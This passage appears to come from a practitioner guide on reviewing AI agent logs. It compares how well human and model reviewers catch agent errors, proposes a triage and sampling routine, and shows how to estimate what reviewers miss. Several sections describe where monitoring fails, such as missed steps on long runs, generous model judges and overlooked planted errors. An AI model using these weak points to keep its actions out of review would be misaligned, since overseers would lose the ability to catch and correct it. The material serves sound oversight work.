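| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 7 minutes |
| Written answer linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 5 minutes |
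| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Reviewers auditing retrieval could make the same mistake, because a log in which every entry matches its query also looks reasonable. The comparison between summaries is rough because each summary came with different tasks.

The third study tested an improved interface. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface. With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise, but we can't assume that a better display makes reviewers more accurate.

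Trained people with enough time can do better. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently look for the first mistake in each run. Software and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores suggest that the task is well defined, though they don't prove that the annotators were right.

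Reviewers who see an existing label may check it less independently than they think. For *ATBench* (2026), five graduate students with experience in agent safety read all 1,000 runs in a benchmark and corrected the labels. They reversed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five runs, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of failure, in 129 runs. The original verdicts may have been very good, or the reviewers may have been inclined to accept them. The study was designed to correct the labels rather than measure the reviewers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

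### What model reviewers catch

Language models read faster and more cheaply, but they often fail to find the decisive step. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the same task as their annotators. The best model found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The six included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and models released since may do better. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task outperformed all six, so size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

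Accuracy falls on long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points worse at finding the first error on the longest quarter of runs. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method that found the decisive step in 52.7% of runs on one benchmark, but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. It was still the best of the methods compared.

DeFA's method makes an average of 8.73 model calls per run. If each call reads 20,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $2, reviewing 400 sessions a month costs about $140. A person who spends ten minutes on each session would need about 67 hours, so cost is rarely a reason not to use models for review.

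How many errors a model catches depends on how much it checks as well as how well it reads. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed short drafts that contained nine financial figures and could look up a limited number of them in company filings. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A reviewer that sees only a summary of a retrieval log is closer to having no lookups than to having nine.

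The same paper gives a way to decide when full checking is worthwhile. A lookup cost three minutes and an undetected error cost ten hours, so checking all nine figures paid off when the chance of an error was above

$$\frac{9 \times 3}{600} = 4.5\%$$

An auditor can apply this ratio to sessions. If a full reading takes 27 minutes and a missed problem wastes ten hours, reading saves time overall when more than 4.5% of such sessions contain a problem. If the reader catches only half of the problems, the threshold doubles to 9%. Missing the deletion of an only copy is so harmful that reading every such case is easy to justify.

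Models also tend to be too generous. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model judge rated AI-written financial work higher than human experts did, even with a detailed scoring guide, though the guide raised the correlation with the experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62. It is therefore better to give a model reviewer the rule, the kind of action it covers and the evidence that would count as a breach than a general instruction such as "look for problems".

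### Letting models sort and people decide

A common reply to these results is that a model only has to choose sessions for a person to read, which is easier than finding the exact step. Rahman and colleagues agree that it's easier, but every model they tested was biased, either raising too many false alarms or missing real failures.

People don't reliably correct such errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

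Suppose an agent has 1,000 sessions in a month, and ten contain a serious problem. A model flags 60% of the bad sessions and 5% of the good ones, so a person reads about 56 sessions instead of 1,000 but never sees four of the bad ones. If that person does as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, they recognise two or three of the six bad sessions the model flagged and raise about five false alarms.

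This is still far better than having a person read 56 sessions at random, which would include an average of about 0.5 bad sessions. But a person's sign-off doesn't mean that a person has checked the whole log. Reading some of the unflagged sessions gives a rough estimate of how much the model misses. If a reviewer reads 100 of them and finds no problems, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the other 844, or about 25 sessions, could still have problems.

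### A review routine

For an agent with 10,000 steps a month, software can do the counting every week. It checks the log for gaps, then computes coverage, retrieval shares, shifts from the previous week and from a fixed baseline, and probe results for labelled rules. These events should then lead to a reading:

| Trigger | What the reader opens | Who reads |
|---|---|---|
| The log has fewer steps than the provider's usage figures | The sessions around the gap, before anyone relies on the statistics | The engineer responsible for the logger |
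| The agent deletes, pays or sends something outside the company | All memory text the model had received in that session | A model, then a person for every action that can't be undone |
| A labelled rule applied but didn't reach the model | The query, the candidates and the rule's margin | Someone who knows why the rule exists |
| An entry joins the busiest tenth, or its share shifts two weeks in a row | The entry's edit history and ten of its queries | Someone who didn't build the retriever |
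| The weekly random sample of 75 steps comes due | Each step and enough of its session to understand it | A person who hasn't seen a model's verdict |

The random sample adds up to 300 steps every four weeks, just over the 299 needed to catch a problem present in 1% of steps. If the team doesn't have time for all the readings, it should raise the thresholds for shifts before cutting the random sample or the readings of irreversible actions.

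*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) offers a workable format for reviewers' notes. Its reviewers mark the earliest error that seriously reduced the agent's chance of completing the task, give it one main label and describe any other effects in a free-text note. Ambiguous cases go to a second reviewer. For a retrieval audit, the note should also record the trigger, the step, the versions of the entries involved, the minutes spent and any repair. Reviewers should write down their own verdict before opening the model's so the team can compare the two.

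The team also needs to know how many problems its readers miss. Every few months, someone can add 20 faulty records to a copy of the review queue, leaving the real log untouched. If the readers find nine, their catch rate is 45%, with a 95% range of about 23% to 68%. At that rate, if readers review 299 steps and record no problem, the team can rule out only problems that occur in more than about 2.2% of steps. The team can make this calculation only if readers also record the steps where they found nothing.
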